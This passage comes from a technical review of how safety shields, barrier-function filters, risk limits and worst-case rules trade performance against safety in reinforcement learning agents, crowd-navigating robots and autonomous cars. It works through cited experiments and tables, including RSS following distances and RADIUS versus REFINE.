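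The last row makes it possible to divide the loss, as with the van's three routes. Avoiding most of the danger with the exact shield lowered the reward by 10.5 points compared with using no shield. The learned shield with the same 100-step horizon had about the same risk but lost another 11.6 points, because it blocked actions that the exact shield would have allowed. In this task, not knowing the probabilities accounted for slightly more than half of the total loss. With a 50-step horizon, the learned shield nearly matched the exact shield's reward but had three times the risk.

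A longer lookahead can also change the outcome abruptly. In another task, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding one where it could slip, then followed its choice for 100 steps. Every shield with a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer allowed the risky road, and the final policy earned a reward of 9.57 but failed in 40.1% of episodes. With a lookahead of 100 steps, the failures disappeared and the reward fell to 5.12.

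Cautious estimates did not always make the agent safer. In an aircraft-avoidance task, the final policy failed in 8.3% of episodes. The agent had found an imperfect route early and gathered plenty of data about it. Better routes looked more dangerous only because the agent had rarely tried them, so the shield kept it on the first route.

To reduce this problem, the agent ignored the shield 5% of the time during training and chose a random action. These random actions produce data that can help unblock an action, but they also mean that the shield does not fully protect the agent during training. Updating the shield also disrupted learning. In three of the five tasks, the reward dropped after the first update because the set of available actions suddenly changed.

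Updating the shield more often reduced both reward and safety in a task where an ant had to get around a predator. With a new shield every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000, the average reward fell from 5.27 to −10.74 and the chance of an unsafe episode rose from 4.5% to 9.7%.

All five tasks were small, with between 202 and 2,000 states. A real machine can have billions of states, and an agent would visit most of them rarely or never. Ignorance could account for a much larger share of the loss on such a machine, unless engineers can leave out the variables that don't affect safety.

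### Shields with a risk budget

Brorholt and colleagues' shield assesses only the risk from the current state onwards and doesn't count risks the agent has already taken. Such a shield can't enforce a limit on the chance of failure over the whole task without sometimes blocking an acceptable plan, as the earlier example with two equally likely rooms and a 50% limit showed.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' robust shield solves this problem by making the agent commit, before it enters a room, to how much risk it would take in each. If the agent assigns 100% to the left room and 0% to the right, the average is 50% and the shield accepts. It then allows only the safe action if the agent ends up in the right room. The shield rejects 100% for both rooms because the average is 100%.

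When the probabilities are known only as intervals, the shield uses the highest average that the intervals allow. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits meets the limit under those worst-case probabilities. They also prove, under some conditions on the model, that the shield permits a policy nearly as good as the best one that meets the limit. The shield is then conservative almost entirely because the intervals are wide, and more data can narrow them.

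*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) describes an earlier shield that needs no model of the environment. It limits the expected cost of unsafe behaviour, using an estimate of future cost that the agent learns as it acts. If the agent's plan would exceed its budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost just often enough to bring the expected cost down to the budget. For example, if the plan has an expected cost of 0.8, the safest action has 0.2 and the budget is 0.5, the agent takes the safest action half the time.

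In the motivating example, the budget is 0.5 and the best permitted policy tosses a coin between two actions, for an expected reward of 0.5. A hard shield would block the riskier action and so rule out that policy. On standard benchmarks, the new shield reduced violations even early in training. However, its guarantee depends on how accurate the learned cost estimate is, and that estimate is likely to be least accurate when training begins. Because the limit applies to average cost, individual runs can also go well over it.

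### A measured trade-off in Risk-Triggered Search

*Risk-Triggered Search* (Deng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar filter to planners that work from camera images. A neural network proposes a plan, a learned model predicts its consequences, and a second network estimates the risk at each stage. If every stage passes, the agent carries out the plan unchanged. Otherwise, a search program scores 385 alternatives and picks the passing plan closest to the original. None of these steps is backed by a proof, and on PointMaze, a set of mazes that the agent had not seen in training, the risk network missed about 4% of dangerous candidate plans and rejected about 11% of safe ones.

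The paper uses two main measures:

safe arrival rate = P(the agent reaches the goal and commits no violation)

violation rate = P(the agent commits a violation, whether or not it reaches the goal)

In PointMaze, a violation is any command that would drive the agent into a wall or another forbidden area, even if the simulator stops it at the edge. The two rates don't have to add up to 100%, because an agent can run out of time without committing a violation.

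Deng and colleagues compared four planners on two other tasks: moving between two rooms and steering a jointed arm to a target. Each task had 200 starting situations, and they used three seeds for every planner except the one without a safety measure.

| Planner | Rooms: safe arrivals | Rooms: violations | Arm: safe arrivals | Arm: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 75.5% | 21.5% | 8.5% | 84.5% |
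| Retrained with a penalty on estimated risk | 76.7% | 21.3% | 10.3% | 73.7% |
| After an alarm, takes the lowest-risk plan found | 74.7% | 2.0% | 50.5% | 22.0% |
| After an alarm, takes the closest plan that passes | 88.2% | 2.3% | 50.2% | 37.8% |

The penalty made little difference, though retraining lasted only 600 learning steps. On the arm tasks, which of the last two planners is better depends on what the owner values. Their safe arrival rates are almost equal, but the lowest-risk planner had far fewer violations and left more runs unfinished without a violation (27.5%, against 12% for the other). The comparison is imperfect because the two planners also replanned at different intervals, and Deng and colleagues limited the last one to four searches per run on these tasks.

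Some of the unfinished runs have a geometric cause that affects projection in general. Suppose a planner wants to move at speed v straight into a wall. The safe options are to stop, or to slide along the wall at some speed w. The squared distance from the original action is v² + w², which is smallest at w = 0, so projection stops the agent. Deng and colleagues add a term for lost speed, which gives

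v² + w² + (v − w)²

and this is smallest at w = v/2, so the agent keeps moving. On PointMaze, the change reduced such stops from 2.1 to 0.7 per run. Safe arrivals rose from 72.1% to 75.8%, and violations rose from 7.6% to 9.1%.

A second PointMaze experiment varied how often the agent could search for a safer plan. In one version, it could search at every alarm. In the other, it could search at no more than half of its decisions and otherwise kept its original plan. Each version had 384 runs.

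| Searches allowed | Safe arrivals | Violations | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every alarm | 75.78% (291 runs) | 9.11% (35 runs) | 15.10% (58 runs) |
| At no more than half of decisions | 83.85% (322 runs) | 15.89% (61 runs) | 0.26% (1 run) |

Deng and colleagues attribute the higher success rate to fewer of the cautious detours that had caused runs to time out. The cap reduced unfinished runs by 57 and increased safe arrivals by 31 and violations by 26. If an unfinished run does no harm, the cap is worthwhile only when a violation is less bad than losing about 1.2 safe arrivals. That might be true for a toy robot that bumps into walls, but it is hardly true for a car.

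## Experiments with robots in crowds and tight spaces

People in a corridor usually move aside for a robot, unlike the walls and obstacles in those simulations. A planner that ignores this can stop the robot even when it has a safe way through.

### The freezing robot problem

Suppose two people walk towards a robot in a corridor 4 m wide. Each is half a metre wide and might drift sideways by up to half a metre per second. After two seconds, each could be anywhere in a band 2.5 m wide, and together the two bands can cover the whole corridor. A planner that requires clear space then has no path, so the robot stops. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot either halts or makes needless detours.

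Predicting each person's movement more accurately helps in sparse crowds, but in dense ones even perfect predictions may not be enough. Suppose four people walk abreast down the same corridor, evenly spaced. The gaps between them, and between them and the walls, are 0.4 m wide, too narrow for a robot 0.5 m wide. Even with exact predictions of where all four will walk, a planner finds no path. If the two people in the middle each step 0.1 m outward, the gap between them widens to 0.6 m, enough for the robot to fit through.

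Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, his doctoral thesis, gives the general argument. Let the planner know the exact future paths z₁ to z_n of n people. The cost of its best plan is

J(n) = min over f_R of c(f_R, z₁, …, z_n)

where f_R is the robot's path and c adds the length of that path to penalties for collisions. Each extra person adds another fixed path to avoid, so J(n) can't fall as the crowd grows, and it rises without limit as the paths fill the floor. Uncertain predictions only make matters worse, because they spread each person over more of the floor.

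The weak point is the assumption that people will follow the same paths whatever the robot does. Trautman concludes that the quality of individual predictions has little to do with whether the robot freezes. This holds for dense crowds but goes too far for moderate ones, where his own analysis allows that better predictions can free the robot.

### Planning for people who make way

A planner could simply assume that everyone will give way to the robot. Trautman rejects this because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. His planner instead treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and estimates how likely each combination of paths is:

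p(f_R, f₁, …, f_n) ∝ ψ × p(f_R) × p(f₁) × … × p(f_n)

Each p is a separate prediction for one person or for the robot, learned from recorded movements. The term ψ links the predictions. For every pair and every moment, it includes the factor

1 − α exp(−d²/2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h is a safety distance and α sets the strength of the effect. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the two would be in the same place, 0.40 at distance h and 0.99 at three times that distance. Combinations in which both sides shift a little therefore become much more likely than ones in which they collide. The planner finds the most likely combination, the robot takes the first step of its own path, and the planner starts again with new observations. If someone doesn't yield, the observations gradually outweigh the assumption of cooperation and the robot goes round.

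This approach gives up any proof of safety, since the robot may head for a gap that doesn't exist yet.

Trautman tested the idea on video of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich. In each of ten runs, the planners had the same start and goal as a real pedestrian crossing a crowd. The comparison planner predicted each person's movement separately and expected no cooperation. Distances are in pixels, and Trautman counted anything above 13 pixels, roughly the width of a person, as safe.

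| | Average path length | Average closest approach | Runs with an approach of 13 pixels or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 378 | 21 | 4 of 10 |
| Cooperative planner | 370 | 23 | 1 of 10 |
| Noncooperative planner | 403 | 28 | 3 of 10 |

The noncooperative planner usually went around the crowd, and its paths were 9% longer than the cooperative planner's. However, the people in the video could not react to either planner. The real pedestrian had already opened the gap, so the test shows that the cooperative planner can anticipate gaps, but not that people will open them for a robot.

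### A robot in a lunchtime crowd

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) reports tests of planners in a cafeteria at Caltech. A wheeled robot with a top speed of 0.3 m/s had to cover 6 m among people collecting their lunch. Overhead cameras tracked the crowd, and the planners considered only the five people most likely to collide with the robot. If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, an operator stopped it and the team counted the run as unsafe.

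The more elaborate of two cooperative planners also used a map of places where people tended to linger, such as the pizza counter, to predict where they were heading. The noncooperative planner had the same map.

The noncooperative planner happened to face denser crowds than the others. To correct for this, the last column below weights each planner's failure rate at each density by how often the noncooperative planner faced that density.

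| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs at equal densities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Cooperative, one goal per person | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Cooperative, several possible goals | 108 | 19% | 32% |

The correction reduces the best planner's advantage from more than threefold to twofold. Some cells contain only a few runs, so the corrected figures are rough. None of the planners performed well in the densest crowds, above about 0.8 people per square metre, where the operator stopped all five runs of the best planner and 15 of 16 runs of the noncooperative one.

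Trautman and colleagues explain that the noncooperative planner found few openings and crept along the walls, where the robot could not steer precisely enough. Its caution towards people made it less safe overall. But this planner had no safety proof either, so the comparison is evidence for modelling cooperation, not for weighing risk instead of allowing only proved-safe actions.

A fourth planner came closer to allowing only proved-safe actions. It could only drive straight ahead, and every tenth of a second it chose the highest speed that passed a collision check. It was never unsafe in 80 runs, but it could not get through crowds averaging more than 0.55 people per square metre, and stood still until they thinned. According to Trautman's thesis, the check rejected speeds with an estimated collision probability above 30%, a threshold the team had tuned to make the robot as bold as possible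 without being unsafe. The check therefore limited risk but did not prove safety. Such a limit can freeze a robot just as a demand for proof can, if the risk estimate does not account for people making way.

Six people also drove the robot by remote control, for 85 runs in all, and never needed an emergency stop. On the runs it completed, the best planner was nearly as fast as they were at most densities.

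Trautman, who developed the cooperative planners, was also the operator who decided when to stop the robot. He followed within a few metres of it, which probably affected how people behaved. The team attempted around 800 runs and reported 488. A replication with an independent operator would make the result much stronger.

The trial also offers anecdotal evidence about how a robot can prompt people to move. The first version, a low base with a single camera arm, went almost unnoticed in crowds above 0.3 people per square metre, so the team gave it a torso-sized frame, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. When people blocked its way, the robot turned on the spot as each new plan pointed it in a different direction. Trautman and colleagues found that people could interpret this more easily than a complete stop, which could mean that the robot was waiting or switched off.

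### Attempts from 2018 to 2023

*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) addresses both the freezing that Trautman and Krause described and a related problem. A dense crowd can hide the landmarks that a robot uses to work out its position, so a robot that keeps moving may still get lost. The planner then has to choose where to drive and where to point the camera with both problems in mind.

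*Frozone* (2020) describes a planner that does not rely on cooperation. It tracks the pedestrians around the robot, identifies those who could cause it to freeze, and steers the robot away from the zone they are about to occupy. The method aims to make freezing rarer in crowds of up to one person per square metre. According to the paper, beyond a certain density a robot can hardly avoid freezing altogether unless people cooperate. In the corridor with four people abreast, the robot would have nowhere else to steer.

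*Safe Hierarchical Navigation in Crowded Dynamic Uncertain Environments* (2023) combines a theoretical safety guarantee with tests among 20 and 50 moving agents. It reports a higher probability of avoiding collisions than existing methods. If that probability was below 100%, the tests sometimes broke the assumptions behind the guarantee, which can easily happen when they concern how a crowd moves.

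### A margin that varies with the uncertainty

A robot can also freeze among obstacles that never move, if it is unsure of its own position. To prove that the robot is safe, a filter has to assume the largest possible position error and keep that much further from everything. Van Dolderen (2025), in *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, varies this margin from place to place. The filter uses a control barrier function, the condition that limits how fast a robot may approach danger, and tightens the condition by

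M = (L₁ + L₂‖u‖) × ε

Here ε is the largest possible position error, u is the commanded velocity, and L₁ and L₂ bound how sharply the terms of the condition can change over a short distance.

An ordinary robust filter uses the largest values of ε, L₁ and L₂ anywhere in the workspace. Van Dolderen first replaces the largest ε with the error bound for the robot's current surroundings, which is smaller where position sensors cover the area well. The full method also calculates L₁ and L₂ from sampled slopes in the area the robot could reach within two control steps. If the robot stalls close to an obstacle, a supervising program lowers the speed limit and shrinks the margin by ignoring the steepest few percent of those slopes.

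In simulation, a robot 1.41 m across its diagonal had to pass through a series of gaps and a cluttered field. Van Dolderen measured conservatism by the spare width of the tightest opening at the point where the robot got stuck, averaged over three runs. The full method got through, so its figure is the least spare width it was shown to need.

| Filter | Spare width, gaps | Spare width, clutter | Reached the goal |
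|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin | 0.97 m | 1.08 m | no |
| Local error bound | 0.45 m | 0.41 m | no |
| Full method | 0.34 m | 0.34 m | yes |

The full method reduced the spare width by 65.2% among the gaps and by 68.5% in the clutter. It might have worked with even less spare width, since the narrowest gap on the course was 1.75 m wide, which left 0.34 m.

The local error bound alone accounted for more than four fifths of the reduction, and it keeps the worst-case guarantee as long as it always covers the true error. The remaining reduction got the robot to its goal but gave up the guarantee, which holds only when the filter counts all the sampled slopes. The slower speed makes a mistake less likely, but it isn't proved safe.

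Even the local bound was statistical in these tests. The simulated errors followed a normal distribution, and the bound was three standard deviations, which van Dolderen treats as 99.7% confidence. At 50 position estimates per second, an error could exceed such a bound about every 7 seconds, although most such errors would do no harm.

The robot with the full method had no collisions in six runs, but that is too few runs to rule out a collision rate of up to 39%. The gain also depended on good sensors. When van Dolderen raised the largest standard deviation of the position error from 0.10 to 0.15 m, the robot got stuck again.

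### CVaR held in reserve

Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed (2025), in *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, switch between two filters instead of adjusting one margin. Most of the time, a simulated car uses a barrier-function filter that can violate its safety condition slightly, at a penalty. When safety deteriorates, the car switches to a filter that limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst 5% of possible positions of the car and the pedestrians.

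A monitor decides when to switch by looking at the last five control steps. A step is good if it satisfies the safety condition with at least a margin δ to spare, and bad otherwise. If no more than M of the last W steps are bad, the car is safe at the end of the window as long as no bad step breaks the condition by more than

δ × μ^M (1 − μ^(W−M)) / (1 − μ^M)

where μ is slightly below 1 and reflects the length of a step. For one bad step in five, this comes to 3.8δ, so four good steps can make up for one bad step nearly four times as large.

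One version of the monitor switches to CVaR as soon as the allowance of bad steps is used up. The other switches only once the solver also fails to find an action that satisfies the ordinary filter. In the hardest simulated case, the car met three pedestrians whose measured positions could be wrong by up to 5 m in each direction. A run succeeded if the car stayed more than 2.8 m from everyone. The distances in the table are averages over successful runs only.

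| Filter | Successful runs | Closest distance to a pedestrian | Distance off the planned route | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter | 67% | 6.3 m | 3.9 m | 22 ms |
| CVaR at every step | 98% | 11.3 m | 4.2 m | 56 ms |
| CVaR after a solver failure | 94% | 7.1 m | 3.2 m | 24 ms |
| CVaR once the allowance is used up | 96% | 8.3 m | 3.6 m | 26 ms |

The ordinary filter ignored the measurement errors, so it is a weak baseline. Compared with using CVaR at every step, switching kept the car 0.6 to 1 m closer to its route but doubled or tripled the failures, which is a poor trade for a car near pedestrians. Speed is the better argument for switching. Chang and colleagues want filters that run 20 to 50 times a second, which leaves at most 50 ms per step, and the filter that used CVaR at every step took 56 ms on their computer.

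The switching filters guarantee safety at the end of each window rather than at every step. This guarantee assumes that the filter always keeps bad steps within the permitted size. In successful runs, the solver found no valid solution on about 16% of steps, so the assumption probably failed at times.

### A safe planner that lost almost nothing

Huang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *ASAP*, presented a planner that met every safety constraint in their main tests and scored about as well as the same planner without constraints. A neural network trained on example movements turns random noise into a complete path, in one step or a few. After each step, a quadratic program corrects the path by solving, for every planned point,

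minimize ‖correction‖² subject to h + ∇h · correction ≥ ρ

where h is the point's distance from the nearest obstacle, negative if the point is inside it. The threshold ρ starts below zero and rises to zero at the last step, so early drafts may cut through obstacles but the finished path may not. The shortest way out of an obstacle is a straight line, along which h rises by exactly one metre per metre. A point 20 cm inside an obstacle therefore moves exactly 20 cm, with no extra margin.

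The table compares the planner with and without these corrections. Violation is the size of the worst constraint breach, measured on a different scale for each task.

| Task | Violation without corrections | Violation with corrections | Score without corrections | Score with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with two new obstacles | 0.42 | 0 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| One-legged hopping under a height limit | 0.01 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
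| Stacking blocks with tighter joint limits | 0.30 | 0 | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| Moving an object with a robotic hand | 0.35 | 0 | 1.07 | 1.10 |

The small gains in the last two rows are well within the variation between runs. Planning safely also took little computing time. ASAP planned a path through the maze in 0.06 seconds, while three earlier methods with safety guarantees took 15 to 36 seconds.

How the planner applied the constraints also mattered. In block stacking, it scored 1.15 when it corrected only the finished path, 1.45 when it enforced the full constraint at every step, and 1.75 when it tightened the constraint gradually. The scores varied widely in all three cases.

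Allowing only proved-safe actions reduced performance little in these tasks. The new obstacles in the maze left at least one route open, so a safe path could score as well as an unsafe one. The planner also knew the exact shape of every obstacle, and none of them moved, so it didn't have to reject paths that were actually safe. In the van example, this is like route D being as fast as route B and the planner being able to prove D safe. But when the team tightened the robot arm's joint limits by 30%, the score fell because the limits ruled out movements that the task needed, and better safety checking can't recover that loss.

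The guarantee also covers only the points of the plan, not the motion between them or how accurately the robot follows it. The planner can always find a correction because corrections act on the plan and not on the motors, whereas the cart's filter could do only what the cart's brakes allowed.

The team also tested the planner on a real robot arm that had to hand ice cream to a person without hitting a juicer, an object absent from the planner's training data. In 20 trials, the arm had no violations and placed the ice cream within about a centimetre of the target. The team assumed accurate position measurements. For potentially unsafe runs, they removed the juicer and checked for collisions against its recorded shape. A person reaching across the counter would have been a harder test, because the planner would have needed a bound on where the hand could go next.

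## Road vehicles in simulated traffic and in service

A car following another on a motorway needs a bound on how hard the car in front can brake. In 2017 the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed a set of such bounds, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A car that obeys RSS keeps a gap long enough to stop in time if both cars brake within the bounds.

### The following distance in RSS

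Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from a worst case. The front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate, a_front. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may still be accelerating at up to a_accel. It then brakes at a rate of at least a_rear. If the rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f, the smallest safe gap is

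d = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)²/(2a_rear) − v_f²/(2a_front)

or zero if this comes out negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while braking.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at 3 m/s². The last column below shows how many cars per hour a lane could carry if every car were 5 m long and kept exactly the required gap.

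| Assumed braking | Gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Both cars at 8 m/s² | 21.1 m | 4,100 |
| Front car at 8 m/s², rear car at 4 m/s² | 83.2 m | 1,200 |
| Front car at 10 m/s², rear car at 4 m/s² | 94.4 m | 1,100 |
| Front car stops instantly, rear car at 4 m/s² | 139.4 m | 700 |

The proof that this gap is enough uses induction, like the one for the cart. Whenever the gap falls below d, the rear car must brake at a_rear or harder once its response time is over, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used theorem-proving software to verify that the lengthwise part of RSS prevents collisions and is optimal.

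The formula gives the shortest gap that is safe under the stated assumptions, so how conservatively a planner following it drives depends on the parameters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a higher a_front covers more cases but makes driving more defensive. At the extreme, the car treats every vehicle ahead as stationary, which isn't workable in normal traffic. They want regulators to set the values. A regulator who sets a_front at 8 m/s² instead of 10 accepts that a few cars can brake harder than the proof assumes. The regulator is therefore still weighing risk against performance, but once for all cars instead of at every decision.

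RSS guarantees only that the car will not cause a crash. On a motorway, a car with others on every side can't stop them from hitting it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a rule against being in that position would keep the car in the parking lot. They aim instead for a car that causes no accidents and allows for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. If everyone obeyed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no collisions.

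Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* predicts that cars using RSS would be responsible for accidents 1,000 times less often than human drivers. The RSS safety proof doesn't establish that figure, because it covers the planner's decisions and assumes correct sensing. According to Mobileye, a Chinese industry standard for driverless cars uses RSS to define the minimum safe distance.

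### What longer gaps do to traffic

Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, tested RSS on 6,146 car-following episodes recorded on Shanghai freeways, 223 of them near-crashes. They also tested a modified version because they considered the original rule too conservative. The modified version replaces the maximum acceleration during the response time with the car's acceleration one time step earlier, or zero if the car was slowing down. It also adds a small gap for standing traffic.

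For two cars at a steady 30 m/s, the first change shortens the gap from 83.2 m to 71.3 m, excluding the standing gap. An automated car's own acceleration is known, so the change reduces safety only slightly unless the engine is still responding to an earlier command. In the Shanghai episodes, the modified rule produced higher average speeds and smaller gaps than the original.

In at least 80% of the near-crashes, RSS made the situation less severe than the human driver had. With one of the two controllers tested, the modified rule raised the average minimum time to collision from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds in most of the near-crashes. Time to collision is how long the cars would take to hit each other if neither changed speed. The comparison favours RSS because Hassanin and colleagues selected these episodes for how close the human drivers came to crashing, and almost any other driver would look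 better on them.

A planner that weighs risk could choose its gap based on the distribution of braking rates. Suppose both cars always brake as hard as they can, and their decelerations independently follow a normal distribution with mean 8 m/s² and standard deviation 0.3 m/s². The other figures are as before.

| Chance of a collision if the front car brakes suddenly | Gap | Cars per lane per hour |
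|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 28.6 m | 3,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 33.3 m | 2,800 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 37.1 m | 2,600 |

Making the planner 10,000 times safer lowers lane capacity by only a fifth, and even the longest of these gaps is less than half the RSS gap of 83.2 m. These figures assume that the rear car always brakes at full strength. If worn tyres limit its braking to 6 m/s², it needs a gap of 41.8 m and hits the car in front from any of the three gaps. The RSS gap is long enough for that car and for many that brake even more weakly.

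Collisions themselves also reduce capacity, because the wreckage blocks the road. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the robotic uncertainty of fully autonomous traffic*, include this in a model of a lane used only by driverless cars. The average time between cars passing a point is

1/s = η + TLp/(vτ)

where s is the capacity and η is the planned time between one car and the next. T is the time needed to clear a crash, L is the length of the road, v is the speed, and p is the chance that a car collides during one time step τ. The table applies the formula to cars that travel 2 seconds apart at 30 m/s on a 5 km road, with 45 minutes to clear a crash and a time step of 0.1 seconds.

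| Chance of a collision per time step | Average driving time between collisions, per car | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | 278,000 hours | 1,800 |
| 1 in 100 million | 2,800 hours | 1,760 |
| 1 in 10 million | 280 hours | 1,470 |
| 1 in 1 million | 28 hours | 550 |

Shorter gaps let more cars through until collisions become frequent, after which capacity falls sharply. In an example from Li and colleagues, limiting the collision rate to 1 in 100 million per time step did not change the gap that maximized capacity, but a limit of 1 in 10 billion required a longer gap. A road operator who cared only about traffic flow would therefore tolerate a collision rate between those two limits. Anyone who also cared about injuries would want a longer gap, even though it would reduce capacity somewhat.

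### A risk limit against worst-case planning

Liu, Adu and colleagues (2023) compared their planner RADIUS, which accepts a limited collision risk, with one that plans for the worst case. Before the drive, RADIUS computes the areas the car could sweep during each possible manoeuvre. While driving, it calculates an upper bound on the probability that another vehicle will be in the swept area, and rejects any manoeuvre whose bound is above the limit. Each plan ends with braking to a stop, which the car carries out if it can't find a new plan in time.

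The worst-case planner, REFINE, uses similar swept areas but ignores probabilities. For each vehicle, it treats a box extending five standard deviations from the predicted position as blocked. A normally distributed position falls outside such a box about one time in a million.

In the main test, a simulated car had to cover 1 km of a three-lane highway with three stationary obstacles and 5 to 25 moving vehicles. Each planner had 10,000 runs. The test included two other planners with risk limits, and all three used a limit of 5%.

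| Planner | Completed the kilometre | Crashed | Stopped safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIUS | 80.3% | 0.8% | 18.9% |
| REFINE (worst case) | 61.0% | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| CCPBA | 44.5% | 0.4% | 55.1% |
| Cantelli MPC | 25.6% | 74.4% | 0.0% |

RADIUS completed 1,930 more runs than REFINE and had about 80 more crashes, or one for every 24 extra completed runs. A crash rate of 0.8% per kilometre means one crash every 125 km, which would be unacceptable on any real road. REFINE's record is much better, but even 10,000 runs without a crash only support a claim of fewer than about one crash per 3,300 km, and the evidence is weaker still if repeated runs of the same scenario tend to end the same way.

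CCPBA did worse than REFINE on both counts, although it was allowed to take risks. On test cases with normally distributed positions, it overestimated the collision risk by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for RADIUS. With a 5% risk limit, an overestimate that large would rule out even a plan that carries no risk. A planner with a risk limit can therefore be more conservative than a worst-case planner if it overestimates the risk.

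Cantelli MPC crashed so often partly because it had no fallback. When it found no acceptable plan, it held its speed and kept searching, and sometimes ran into the vehicle ahead. It also checked risk only at separate instants, so a crash could happen between them.

RADIUS crashed far less often than its limit allowed because it still tends to overestimate risk. The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. Liu and colleagues extend it to the whole drive by applying the 5% limit to each new plan, but the risks of successive plans can add up, as they did for the racing car with two curves.

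A second experiment varied the limit. The car had to turn left across two lanes of oncoming traffic, with 1,000 runs at each setting.

| Risk limit | Crashed | Average time for successful turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0% | 8.9 s |
| 5% | 0.1% | 8.8 s |
| 10% | 0.5% | 8.2 s |
| 20% | 1.3% | 6.1 s |
| 50% | 4.4% | 5.9 s |

The most rewarding increase in the limit, from 10% to 20%, saved 2.1 seconds per turn but caused about one extra crash in every 125 turns, or less than four and a half minutes saved per extra crash. From 20% to 50%, the saving falls to about 6 seconds per extra crash. No sensible owner would accept either trade, so only the first row of the table is useful. The experiment doesn't cover the much lower limits that a public road would require.

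*Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments* (2019) found a similar pattern at a simulated left turn. The car took longer with a low risk limit because it waited for a more certain estimate of the other driver's intentions. It succeeded less often with a high limit because it sometimes acted on a wrong estimate.

### Spending some time outside the safety envelope

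Another way to relax a worst-case rule is to let the car break it occasionally. A safety envelope is the region a car must stay in to satisfy a rule such as the RSS gap. Bernhard and Knoll (2021), in *Risk-Constrained Interactive Safety under Behavior Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving*, argue that strict envelopes make driving in dense traffic inefficient, and cite studies in which human drivers accept some probability of leaving the envelope. Their planner also allows some probability of a violation, up to a chosen limit, as it searches through possible sequences of moves by all the vehicles.

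In simulation, the planner outperformed the alternatives Bernhard and Knoll tried, and the car violated the envelope about as often as the limit allowed. A limit on violations is easier to verify than a limit on crashes, because violations are frequent enough to count.

Leaving the envelope is much less serious than crashing. Suppose a car is closer than the RSS gap for 10% of its driving time, and the car ahead makes an emergency stop once in 10,000 hours. If the two were independent, they would coincide once in 100,000 hours. They probably coincide more often, because dense traffic leads to both short gaps and sudden braking. Even when they coincide, the rear car may brake hard enough to avoid a collision. An owner who sets a limit on violations therefore still needs to know how many of them end in a crash.

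The envelope also depends on sensor data, so even a worst-case rule involves a risk limit when that data is uncertain. Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, add a second risk limit that caps the probability that the car's envelope is smaller than the one it would need with perfect perception.

### A worst-case filter on a full-size car

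In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks*, Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2018) combined the two methods on a full-size test car. Two cars started side by side and had to swap lanes within a short distance, as cars do near motorway exits. A planner that predicted the other driver's likely behaviour chose a path about three times a second. A safety filter then checked the steering and braking commands 100 times a second against the worst that the other driver could do.

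The filter used Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which works backwards from failure to find the safe set. Modeling the two cars together took seven state variables, and the computation took about 16 hours on a grid of 10 million points, which Leung and colleagues regard as coarse. During the drive, the filter only had to look up the stored value V, the worst-case distance between the cars. It did not restrict the planner until V fell to a small buffer, and then it allowed only commands that would stop V from falling further.

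For safety, the other car was either virtual, with a person steering it by joystick, or a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled model. The person sometimes swerved the other car straight at the test car. Without the filter, the test car did not react. An older type of filter, which switches to the strongest possible evasive manoeuvre, sent the test car well outside its lane. The new filter made it swerve and brake only as much as needed, and it still completed the lane swap.

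However, V fell below zero in every case, so a driver trying to cause a collision could have succeeded. The proof assumed that the car could turn its front wheels instantly, but moving them from one extreme to the other took about a second. V could drop from 0.5 to −0.3 m in a few tenths of a second, faster than the steering could respond.

A larger buffer would not have solved the problem. The cars started side by side with V at about 0.5 m, so any buffer above that would have pushed the test car out of its lane at the start, even if the other driver was considerate. The model's assumptions were too optimistic about the test car and too pessimistic about the other car, which could change direction instantly in the model. A more accurate model would need one or two more state variables, which may make the grid too large to compute.

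Leung and colleagues conclude that absolute safety on a crowded road may be unrealistic. They suggest using V as a cost when no safe action remains, and redefining it to reflect how severe a collision would be. The car would then choose a glancing collision over a head-on one. A filter that only classifies actions as proved safe or not can't help the car choose at that point, because every action fails the check.

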